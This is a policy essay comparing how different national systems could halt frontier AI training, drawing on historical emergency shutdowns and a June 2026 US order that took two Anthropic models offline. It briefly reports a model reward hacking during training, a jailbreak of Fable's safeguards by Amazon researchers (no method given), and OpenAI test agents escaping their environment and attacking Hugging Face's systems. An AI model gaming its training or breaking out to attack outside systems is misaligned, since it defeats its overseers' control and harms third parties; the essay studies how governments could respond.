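# Could a government halt frontier AI training? A comparison of national systems

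## What halting frontier training means, and four kinds of national system

Frontier training means training an AI model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time. A few companies do it, nearly all of them American or Chinese, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a small city. A halt is a binding or effective stop to training runs above a stated size, and a pause is a halt with an expected end. Whether and how quickly a government could bring about a halt depends on what the law lets it order, how much it knows about where the computing happens, and what the companies need from it.

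Interest in the question grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints on capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez (2026) recounts both appeals in *The Law of Stop*. Both depend on the companies' consent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk could still restrain it without that consent. Barnett thinks they could at present, but that their ability to do so is eroding as chips spread and training methods improve.

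### What a frontier training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means setting the weights. A computer passes examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

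In pre-training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a general base model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, they then refine that model with further examples and feedback, which takes less computing and more human labour. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity called inference.

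The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its computers perform. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. The largest run on record in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The true record is probably higher, since the leading companies have published little about their runs since early 2025.

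Governments that want to regulate large training runs usually set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty or ban applies. Compute is a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which regulators would rather target directly. But, as Belfield explains, people often learn what a model can do only after its training has ended, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance. When Belfield wrote, in September 2024, no training run had reached 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025, and Epoch AI has projected about thirty models above it by the start of 2027. A halt on training above 10^26 FLOP would now cover a good deal of training that is no longer at the frontier.

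The chips are housed in warehouses built for them. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the usual unit of comparison) in mid-2026, drew about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Such buildings are hard to hide, and Epoch AI compiles its *AI data centers* database from satellite images and permits.

The company training a model may not own the data centre it uses. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses. Oracle owns the site at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, while Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres. In general, OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has also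 agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor xAI. So a training run often involves two companies, a developer that decides what to compute and a cloud provider that controls the machines. That complicates an order to halt, but it also gives a government a second company to approach if the developer refuses.

The length of a training run matters a great deal for a halt. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size every month. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about five GPT-4s, so the site could finish one in roughly a week if all of it were used for that run.

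Developers have mostly used the extra capacity to train bigger models, and the length of their runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would do as well. A government would therefore have months to act against a typical frontier run, and possibly only days against a run just over the legal threshold.

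### Training, release and use

"Stopping AI" may mean stopping a model's training, stopping its release, or shutting down a model that people already use. Companies did all three in 2026, and Perez describes an example of each.

In February Anthropic rolled back part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, where a model scores well in training in ways its developers did not intend. In April the company froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August, so for months nobody outside the company could have known that training had stopped or restarted.

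The other two acts were more public. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT 5.6, a model it had already built, because the US government asked it to. On 12 June, Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable's public release. The government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and it could not sort its users by nationality. That order concerned access to finished models, so it is not proof that the government can stop a training run.

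Stopping training is physically the easiest of the three to enforce, at least for now, because a government only has to watch a modest number of very large buildings. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to worry about every copy and every small cluster that could run one, and it can hardly prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

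The line between training and use is not perfectly sharp. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting post-training as a separate capacity from restricting training and restricting inference. The distinction matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A halt on large training runs would leave much of that unrestricted, so it would slow the growth of capability without stopping it.

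### The five steps of a halt

Any halt has five steps: decide, order, locate, stop, and keep stopped. First, the officials whose agreement the system requires must conclude that a halt is warranted. Second, they must issue an order that binds the right companies or that those companies will obey anyway. Third, someone must establish which chips, in which buildings, are working on a run above the threshold. Fourth, the developer must end the run, the cloud provider must cut off access to the machines, or someone must cut the power. An official must then confirm that the run has ended. Fifth, someone must prevent a restart, whether on the same machines, on smaller ones or in another country.

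The time before a run ends is the sum of the time taken by the first four:

T = t(decide) + t(order) + t(locate) + t(stop)

Training continues during T. Suppose a run has forty days left when officials begin to discuss it. If T is ten days, the halt prevents the last thirty days of training. If T is forty days, the model is finished, and the government faces the much harder problem of controlling copies of it.

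The sum is an upper limit because the steps can overlap. Most of what a state can do to speed up a halt has to be done before a crisis. A government that keeps an up-to-date register of large clusters will already have located most of them, and one with a standing power to order a stop does not need to spend weeks looking for a legal basis.

Keeping training stopped does not add to T, but it determines how long the halt lasts. A country can be good at stopping training and bad at keeping it stopped, or the reverse. For example, a call from the right official might end a run in an afternoon, but the run might resume abroad within the month. Developers save copies of the weights as they train, so an interrupted run need not start over.

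Barnett describes a plan that illustrates what a lasting halt would require. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states check that they had done so. The plan restricts research because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take between about 2×10^24 and 3×10^25 FLOP a year from now. Because the range is so wide, a regulator could not know in advance how fast to lower the threshold.

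### Three levers

Governments have three main tools for completing these steps. Legal authority is the power to order a stop and punish a company that ignores the order. Compute visibility is knowing who has large clusters of AI chips, where the clusters are and what they are running. Procurement leverage is the pressure a state can apply because it buys from a developer, funds it, supplies it with computing power or owns part of it.

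Visibility matters most when officials need to locate a training run and when they need to confirm that it has ended. Barnett and colleagues write that authorities must know where the hardware is to inspect it or shut it down. A government can also use its leverage as a customer instead of a legal order. OpenAI's delay of GPT 5.6 rested on voluntary agreements with the government, and the company complied under protest. In some countries officials routinely rely on administrative guidance, an official request without legal force that firms usually obey because they depend on the state's goodwill.

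*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button", divides the matter slightly differently, naming technical containment, traceability and regulatory authority as the points where a regime could intervene. Traceability is close to compute visibility, and regulatory authority is close to legal authority. Containment, meaning technical limits on what the chips can do, would shorten the stopping step where it had been built in advance. The list omits money, which seems a gap when comparing countries, because some governments with weak AI laws are still the customer, investor or landlord that a developer can least risk offending.

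A government may also have a legal lever that it cannot use. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how states turn AI resources into usable control, Tran (2026) observes that regulators may hold strong legal powers but have too few qualified staff to use them.

### Four kinds of national system

National systems can be sorted into four kinds by how they arrange these levers. In an integrated system, such as China's, the ruling authority can direct developers, regulators, finance and infrastructure through one chain of command. A champion-based system centres on one or two developers that the state backs, as France, within the European Union, backs Mistral AI. In a conglomerate-based system, a few diversified business groups own the developers, the data centres and related industries. South Korea and Japan come closest to this. In a distributed system, such as that of the United States,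 several independent developers and cloud companies compete, and public power is divided.

Four questions place a country among them.

| | Integrated | Champion-based | Conglomerate-based | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the developers? | Private and state-linked firms that take direction from the ruling authority | Private investors, with state backing | Diversified business groups | Private investors and listed technology companies |
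| Who owns the computing? | Domestic cloud and telecom firms | The champion in part, and outside cloud companies | Mostly the same groups | Cloud companies, often separate from the developer |
| How many developers are there? | Many, under one authority | One or two | A few | Several |
| How many officials must agree? | A small leadership | A national government, and for France also EU bodies | A ministry or cabinet | Several agencies, perhaps also Congress and the courts |

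Each question affects a different part of the delay. The number of officials who must agree largely determines how long a decision takes. The number of developers determines how many companies an order has to reach. If the developer and the data centre have the same owner, one instruction may be enough to find and end the training run. Otherwise, the government may need the cooperation of a cloud company with its own contracts and lawyers. Ownership of the developers shows where the state can apply pressure without a law.

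Real states mix these types. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared five countries' AI industries and found hybrids along a spectrum. China, for example, has private conglomerates such as Alibaba, which owns and uses a large AI data centre at Zhangbei. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says Beijing's method is to steer, and argues that an outright takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs on whom China's position depends. The Chinese state has also invested in the developer DeepSeek. This looks like backing a champion, but a commentator in The Wire China thinks that reading is naive and sees the investment as part of managing a much wider ecosystem.

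The United States fits its label no better. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, rents part of it to other companies and trains frontier models at Google DeepMind. Five American companies, including Alphabet, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American AI development is spread fairly widely among developers, but ownership of the computers is rather concentrated, which may matter more for a halt.

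Counting the officials on an organisation chart may understate how long a chain of command is in practice, because local governments have interests of their own. Wu (2025), writing about relations between central and local government in AI regulation, argues that technology companies exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their own interests.

A halt would also achieve far more in some of the four kinds of system than in others. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing and China about 15%, according to CSET. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations made 79, American ones 68 and all others 17. This count somewhat overstates China's position because it does not account for the models' size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre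 at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But on either measure, the strongest models come from China and the United States. A halt in France or South Korea would mostly stop training that is behind the frontier. France and South Korea are worth studying for how their arrangements work, and because other states are more like them than like China or the United States.

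### What AI law already provides

The many AI laws of recent years have not settled who can order a stop. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything.

The forty include laws, orders and agreements that exist mainly to govern AI, from single states up to international bodies, and the rest are technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Perez left out laws on older activities that now happen to involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that forbid a particular output without governing how a system operates. He does not regard the list as exhaustive. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem. If they count as one, the proportion is seven in twenty-eight, which is still low.

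A requirement qualified if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or made developers build in the capacity to halt. The seven instruments with a qualifying requirement are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, China's 2023 measure on generative AI services and its 2026 measure on human-like interactive services, two South Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

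None of the seven is directed at a training run, and no instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Three of them, the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law, apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or its use, for instance by suspending the service or revoking a customer's licence. Only one binding provision, in the EU act, applies to a general-purpose model, and it concerns whether the model may stay on the market. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down training, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

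The companies' own frameworks mention development but have no legal force. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that level for a model called Astra. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued development.

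Perez's count is good evidence that laws written for AI provide almost no means of halting training. It is much weaker evidence that governments lack the power to do so, because his criterion excludes general laws on exports, emergencies, public safety and electricity, which can bind an AI company like any other. The order of June 2026 was an export-control directive, which restricts the transfer of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and it did not rely on any of the forty. A government that needed to act quickly would probably look first to older powers of this kind.

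## Emergency orders that stopped an industry within days

Governments have occasionally used general powers to stop a lawful industry at short notice. In October 1942 the United States ordered its gold mines to close. On 11 September 2001 it cleared its airspace within hours of the first terrorist attack. In March 2011 Germany took its oldest nuclear reactors offline a week after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant. In each case the activity stopped, although German courts later found the reactor order unlawful.

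### The gold mines, 1942

By 1942 the United States was short of copper, which it used in almost all its ammunition, and short of miners to dig it. The War Production Board, the agency that directed wartime industry, had already cut most gold mines off from new machinery and spare parts. That summer its labour officials proposed closing them so that the miners would move to copper mines.

*Order L-208*, McKinney's (2018) history of the closure, reports that the Board's own mining experts expected the men to go to shipyards and aircraft factories instead. On 1 October mine owners came to Washington and argued with officials for five hours. By the evening the Board's staff had concluded that a closure would release 3,270 men, of whom only 600 had the underground skills that copper mines needed. The head of the Board's mining branch said that the owners would get six months to close. The next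 day the War Department wrote to demand immediate closure. On 6 October an army general repeated the demand to the Board's leaders, who gave in.

The Board issued Order L-208 two days later. The text reprinted by the Supreme Court carries the name of Ernest Kanzler, the Board's Director General for Operations, although McKinney says that the chairman, Donald Nelson, signed it. The order's legal basis was a 1940 statute, as amended, that let the president allocate scarce materials whenever he was "satisfied" that defence needs would cause a shortage. The president had delegated that power to the Board.

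The order barred mines from breaking new ore after seven days, and after sixty days it barred all work except the minimum needed to keep a mine safe and in repair. Wilful violation was a crime. Small mines were exempt, and others could appeal. The closest thing to a count of the mines affected comes from *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), in which the U.S. Court of Claims said that in March 1942 more than two hundred gold mines lost the serial numbers they needed to buy supplies and never got them back.

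The Board published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so it did not have to contact each mine. The newspaper in Grass Valley, California, reported it a day earlier. An army officer who toured the mining districts heard grumbling but met no resistance. The sixty days ended on 7 December.

The order failed as a way to find copper miners. The Court of Claims found that no more than a hundred gold miners went to other mines and stayed a year. The Board still kept the order in force until 30 June 1945, partly because its officials feared that the men who had moved would go home if the gold mines reopened. Many gold mines never fully recovered. The Idaho Maryland mine in Grass Valley was spending $75,000 a month on maintenance while swelling rock crushed its timbers.

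The owners sued under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In 1956 the Court of Claims sided with six of them. It reasoned that the order had removed the only profitable use of a gold mine. It also reasoned that conserving materials could not have been the real purpose, because earlier rules had already cut the mines off from supplies.

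The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote for the majority that the government had temporarily forbidden one activity to free equipment and labour for the war, without occupying, using or taking physical possession of the mines or their equipment. The owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation, so the government owed them nothing. It had expected to owe between $30 million and $60 million if it lost.

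The Court distinguished between stopping a use and taking property. In the majority's view, a government that commandeers a mine has to pay because it acquires something, but it acquires nothing by forbidding digging. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought this distinction was a formality. The government had wanted the mines idle and the miners discharged, and the order achieved both, with the same effect on the owners as a temporary seizure.

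An earlier Court of Claims case concerned a 1941 order that forbade owners of raw silk to sell it to anyone but the government or buyers it named. The court held that the order was a taking because the owners were now holding the silk for the government's use. By analogy, an order not to use AI chips for training above a certain size resembles the gold order, while an order to reserve those chips for the government resembles the silk order. The analogy is limited, because *Central Eureka* concerned a temporary wartime restriction and the Court said that each case depends on its own circumstances. The government also had statutory authority for the gold order, which President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

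### The airspace, 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal mandate to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation, so there was little doubt that it could order all aircraft to land. Many of its controllers worked at 22 regional centres, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004). A national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw daily air traffic, and headquarters in Washington had ultimate responsibility.

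On 11 September the stop began near the bottom of this hierarchy. At 9:06 a.m. the New York centre halted take-offs in its own airspace, according to a timeline by the aviation news service AIN (2007). Two minutes later it ordered aircraft already flying there to leave. The FAA has never identified who gave those orders. At 9:26 its administrator, Jane Garvey, halted take-offs nationwide, and at 9:29 she signed the written version. Aircraft already in the air outside New York could continue to their destinations.

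At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to an annotated record of the morning's communications in the Rutgers Law Review. Garvey later told Congress that the order came at 9:45. So a manager at the Command Center, not the head of the agency or a cabinet member, gave the decisive order. The formal notice closing the country's airports followed at 10:39.

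Counts of the aircraft in the air vary slightly. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) gives about 4,500, and the FAA's later figure was 4,546. Garvey told Congress that 4,873 were flying under instrument rules, which place an aircraft under a controller's direction, but gave no figure for light aircraft flying by sight. It is less certain when the sky was clear. AIN gives the official time as 2:16 p.m., probably a misprint for 12:16, because it also reports that field reports put the last landings "as late as" 2:07. Clearing the sky over the continental United States therefore took between two and a half and four and a half hours.

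The FAA could move this quickly because controllers were already tracking these aircraft on radar and directing their pilots by radio. Pilots who disobeyed could lose their FAA licences. The pilots also had strong reasons to cooperate, and they would have had to land within hours anyway as their fuel ran low.

Planning seems to have mattered less. In 1971 the FAA and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wrote detailed procedures for clearing the airspace in an emergency. According to AIN, the officials in charge in 2001 probably didn't know about them. They improvised much the same procedures.

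The main argument about money took place in Congress, which passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act ten days after the attacks. The Act set aside $5 billion to compensate airlines for losses from the grounding and the attacks. Taxpayers therefore covered part of the losses in 2001, whereas the mine owners had borne their own in 1942.

### Germany's oldest reactors, 2011

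The German order involved more authorities, because the country's states supervise nuclear plants on behalf of the federal government. Joachim Wieland, a German legal scholar, gives the sequence in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* (2014). The earthquake struck on 11 March. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a safety review of all German reactors. The next day she and the premiers of five states said that the seven oldest reactors in operation would shut down during the review. On 16 March the federal environment ministry wrote to the states, asking them to issue the orders and supplying the reasons they should give. On 18 March the environment ministry of Hesse ordered the power company RWE to shut down Biblis A for three months.

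A second order that day forbade RWE to restart Biblis B, which was already offline for an overhaul. The ministry's senior official signed for Hesse, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a state parliamentary inquiry's report. His specialist staff had raised legal doubts. The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows a regulator to suspend a plant's operation when there is danger. It argued that after Fukushima the mere suspicion of danger was enough.

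RWE shut down Biblis A immediately, as the industry news service World Nuclear News reported in *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. It may not have had to. Hesse had not declared the order immediately enforceable, and a legal challenge would have had a "postponing effect", according to a court statement about a similar order, quoted by the energy journalist Martin Lynch. RWE sued on 1 April, two weeks after it had complied, and did not restart the reactor. The order expired on 18 June. Biblis A still stayed off until 6 August, when an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act ended its licence for good. For those last seven weeks neither the order nor the new law was keeping it shut. (Japan closed its own Hamaoka plant that May with a request that had no legal force.)

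In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that both orders had been unlawful. The ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing, shown any concrete danger at Biblis, or weighed whether a shutdown was proportionate. It had also deferred to the chancellor and the premiers when the law required it to use its own judgement. That December the Federal Administrative Court refused to hear Hesse's appeal, more than two years after the reactors had closed permanently.

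The lack of a hearing would have been much easier to avoid than the lack of evidence, since a hearing need not take long. The War Production Board heard the mine owners a week before it closed their mines, and a day's meeting with RWE might have met the requirement. Evidence of danger at Biblis itself was hard to supply because the accident had happened in Japan. Wieland argues that parliament could lawfully have ended nuclear power at once, but the amendment took until August, and the unlawful order kept the reactors off in the meantime.

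Companies that had complied without suing struggled to win compensation. EnBW, which owned two of the reactors, sought €261 million from the federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg (Lang and Lang, *EnBW*, 2016). A Bonn court rejected the claim because the company had not immediately used "all legal means available" (Deutsche Welle, *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*). In April 2011, EnBW had questioned the order's legality but said in the same statement that it would not sue. A Hanover court dismissed a €382 million claim by another operator, E.ON, for much the same reason (Clean Energy Wire, *Court rules against E.ON claim for damages from nuclear phase-out*, 2016). E.ON had argued that no court would have decided within the order's three months. RWE, which had sued in time, claimed €235 million (World Nuclear News, *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*).

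These rulings could make the next shutdown harder. A company that complies and waits risks losing its claim, so a well-advised company would now sue on the first day, and in Germany the suit might suspend the order. The government could declare the order immediately enforceable, but would then have to defend that decision in court too. Ownership may also affect who sues. *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, from World Nuclear News, links EnBW's decision not to contest the shutdown to Baden-Württemberg's 45% stake in the company.

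### Why the stops were fast

The four steps that determine how long a halt takes (decide, order, locate and stop) show where each government spent its time.

| | Gold mines | Airspace | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | A summer of argument, ending 6 October | About 40 minutes after the first regional halt | Four days after the earthquake |
| Order | Two days | Minutes | Three days |
| Locate | Mines already registered for supplies | Most aircraft already on radar | Reactors already licensed |
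| Stop | Seven days for new ore, sixty for the rest | Two and a half to four and a half hours | At once |

All three governments already knew about the sites or aircraft involved, and each could act through an existing licence or channel of command. In 2001 and 2011, people could also see the danger on television. The gold mines fit this pattern least well. They were the most scattered, the case against them rested on disputed labour statistics, and they took the longest to close.

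Three successful stops cannot prove that these conditions are necessary. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining had to cover machines in many more places, and the United States paused some risky virus research in 2014 by withholding funding. But the conditions explain much of why the three stops were so fast, so it matters how far they hold for AI data centres.

### Known sites

AI data centres come closest to meeting the first condition, at least at the very top of the scale. A site that draws a gigawatt is about as easy to find as a nuclear reactor. How many smaller sites a government would also need to know about depends on where it sets the threshold. The minimum number of chips for a run is

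chips = C / (r × t)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, r is the useful speed of one chip and t is the length of the run. Suppose an Nvidia H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, and a developer is willing to train for nine months. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 11,000 chips, and a run the size of Grok 4, at 5×10^26, needs about 54,000. The data centre at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000. So a halt at 10^26 FLOP would require officials to know about sites with less than a sixtieth of New Carlisle's capacity, and a developer could split a run between sites that are smaller still.

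The gold order avoided a similar problem by exempting lode mines that had produced 1,200 tons of ore or less in 1941. The exemption was safe because a small mine cannot become a large one without digging more ore. A compute threshold is less stable because a small cluster can do more as training methods improve.

Knowing the location of a data centre is also less useful to an official than knowing the location of a reactor. A running reactor violates the order, but the chips in a data centre may be training a frontier model, answering users' questions or running many small experiments, and officials cannot tell which from a satellite photograph. They could shut down the whole site, but that would also interrupt service to any hospitals, banks or other customers renting computing there. To stop only the training run, they would need information from the developer or the cloud company.

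### A licence or a channel of command

Data centres meet the second condition much less well. German nuclear regulators could suspend an existing licence, and American air traffic controllers were already giving pilots instructions, but a developer generally needs no licence to begin a training run, and no official routinely tells it what to compute. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and that American state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

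AI systems already in use offer some evidence of how much this matters. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. A training run in a data centre probably belongs in the first group, because the operator can end the job or cut the power, and the harder problem is establishing who has the authority to order this.

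A government that has no power to stop an activity may still have power over the inputs that activity needs, which for AI training are chips and electricity. In the 1956 gold mine case, Chief Judge Jones of the U.S. Court of Claims argued in dissent that the Board had no authority to order the mines closed. He said it did have authority to forbid them to use critical materials, and that this alone would have closed them.

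Cutting off new supplies does little to stop work already under way. In October 1942, Homestake, a large gold mine in South Dakota, had enough materials and equipment to keep operating for a considerable time. Similarly, a data centre with its chips installed could finish its current training run after a ban on new deliveries. An order to stop using the chips or to cut the power would take effect at once.

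The companies' readiness to obey helped in all three cases, and AI developers may be less willing. Pilots wanted to land, the mine owners had sons and neighbours at war, and RWE was one of a few operators that dealt with the same regulators every year. An AI developer in the middle of a costly run may believe that if it stops, a competitor abroad will finish first. But a developer would lose less by stopping than the mines did. Rock crushes the timbers of an idle mine, while saved weights do not decay, so in a short halt a developer would mainly lose time on expensive chips.

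### A visible danger

The third condition is the least likely to hold. Perez contrasts AI with an escalator, where the hazard is plain and anyone present may press the stop button. During a training run, the evidence that a model is becoming dangerous would probably be test results that few people outside the company have seen and that experts can interpret differently.

Even when an incident has occurred, its cause may not be clear at first. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, Perez reports. By comparison, Germany announced its shutdown within four days of the earthquake.

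A visible disaster would speed up a decision to halt training, but the German case shows that it may not provide the legal grounds. After Fukushima, Merkel and five premiers made up their minds in a weekend, but the court wanted evidence about RWE's Biblis plant itself. If one company's model caused serious harm, a government might want to halt training at every company, and the others would argue, as RWE could, that nothing had gone wrong at their sites.

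Whether a court upheld a halt to training would depend largely on how the power was worded. The American wartime statute required only that the president be satisfied that a shortage would result, and the Supreme Court accepted the Board's reasoning even though the order had moved so few miners. The Hessian judges applied the German act as requiring a concrete danger or a well-founded suspicion of one. A power to halt training would be more likely to survive review if it required an official's reasoned judgement about a class of models rather than proof of danger at each data centre, though a power worded that way would also be easier to misuse.

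## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law, a broad older power, to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night, none of Anthropic's customers could use either model. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### From release to withdrawal

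Anthropic released both models, which were the same model underneath, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners for cyber-defence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and nobody had objected.

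*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that trust was already low. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecom company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

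On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of early Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

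Anthropic left the models up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter took effect immediately, although some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey it. If the call came at 1 p.m., that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

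The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. It warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers by about 10 p.m.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seems to have wanted that result. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that evening that the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

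The withdrawal came about a day after Jassy's call. The government took most of that time to decide, and Anthropic complied in less than five hours. Nobody had to locate anything, because Anthropic ran the service. The government probably spent more than a day on the decision, since the National Security Agency had wanted controls before the release.

### Amazon's part

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reports. So the complaint came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success.

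Accounts conflict on why Amazon complained. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the finding during a call about something else, and that White House officials told him to take it to Bessent. The Financial Times reported that he had raised only broader worries about frontier models. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

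The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. That may prove right, but the June episode is weak evidence for it when it comes to training. Amazon's researchers found the weakness by sending requests to a finished model, which requires no special knowledge of what the data centres are doing. Anthropic itself then turned the models off. To halt training, a government would want a cloud provider to report what a customer was training and, if necessary, cut off the customer's access to machines. No published account describes Amazon doing either.

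### The return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. The talks ended on Tuesday without a deal, then resumed. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. In his letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he also let foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic use it, but he did not mention Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms and later on those of the cloud companies.

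Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases, the classifier stops the method Amazon reported. When it blocks a request, the user is passed to an older model. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with officials on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. In the letter, the government reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over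 the order. Anthropic separately promised to give officials access to its most capable models before release.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, but only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release while officials looked into security concerns. Everyone else got access in July.

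According to Perez, the request was based on a voluntary testing agreement that OpenAI had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

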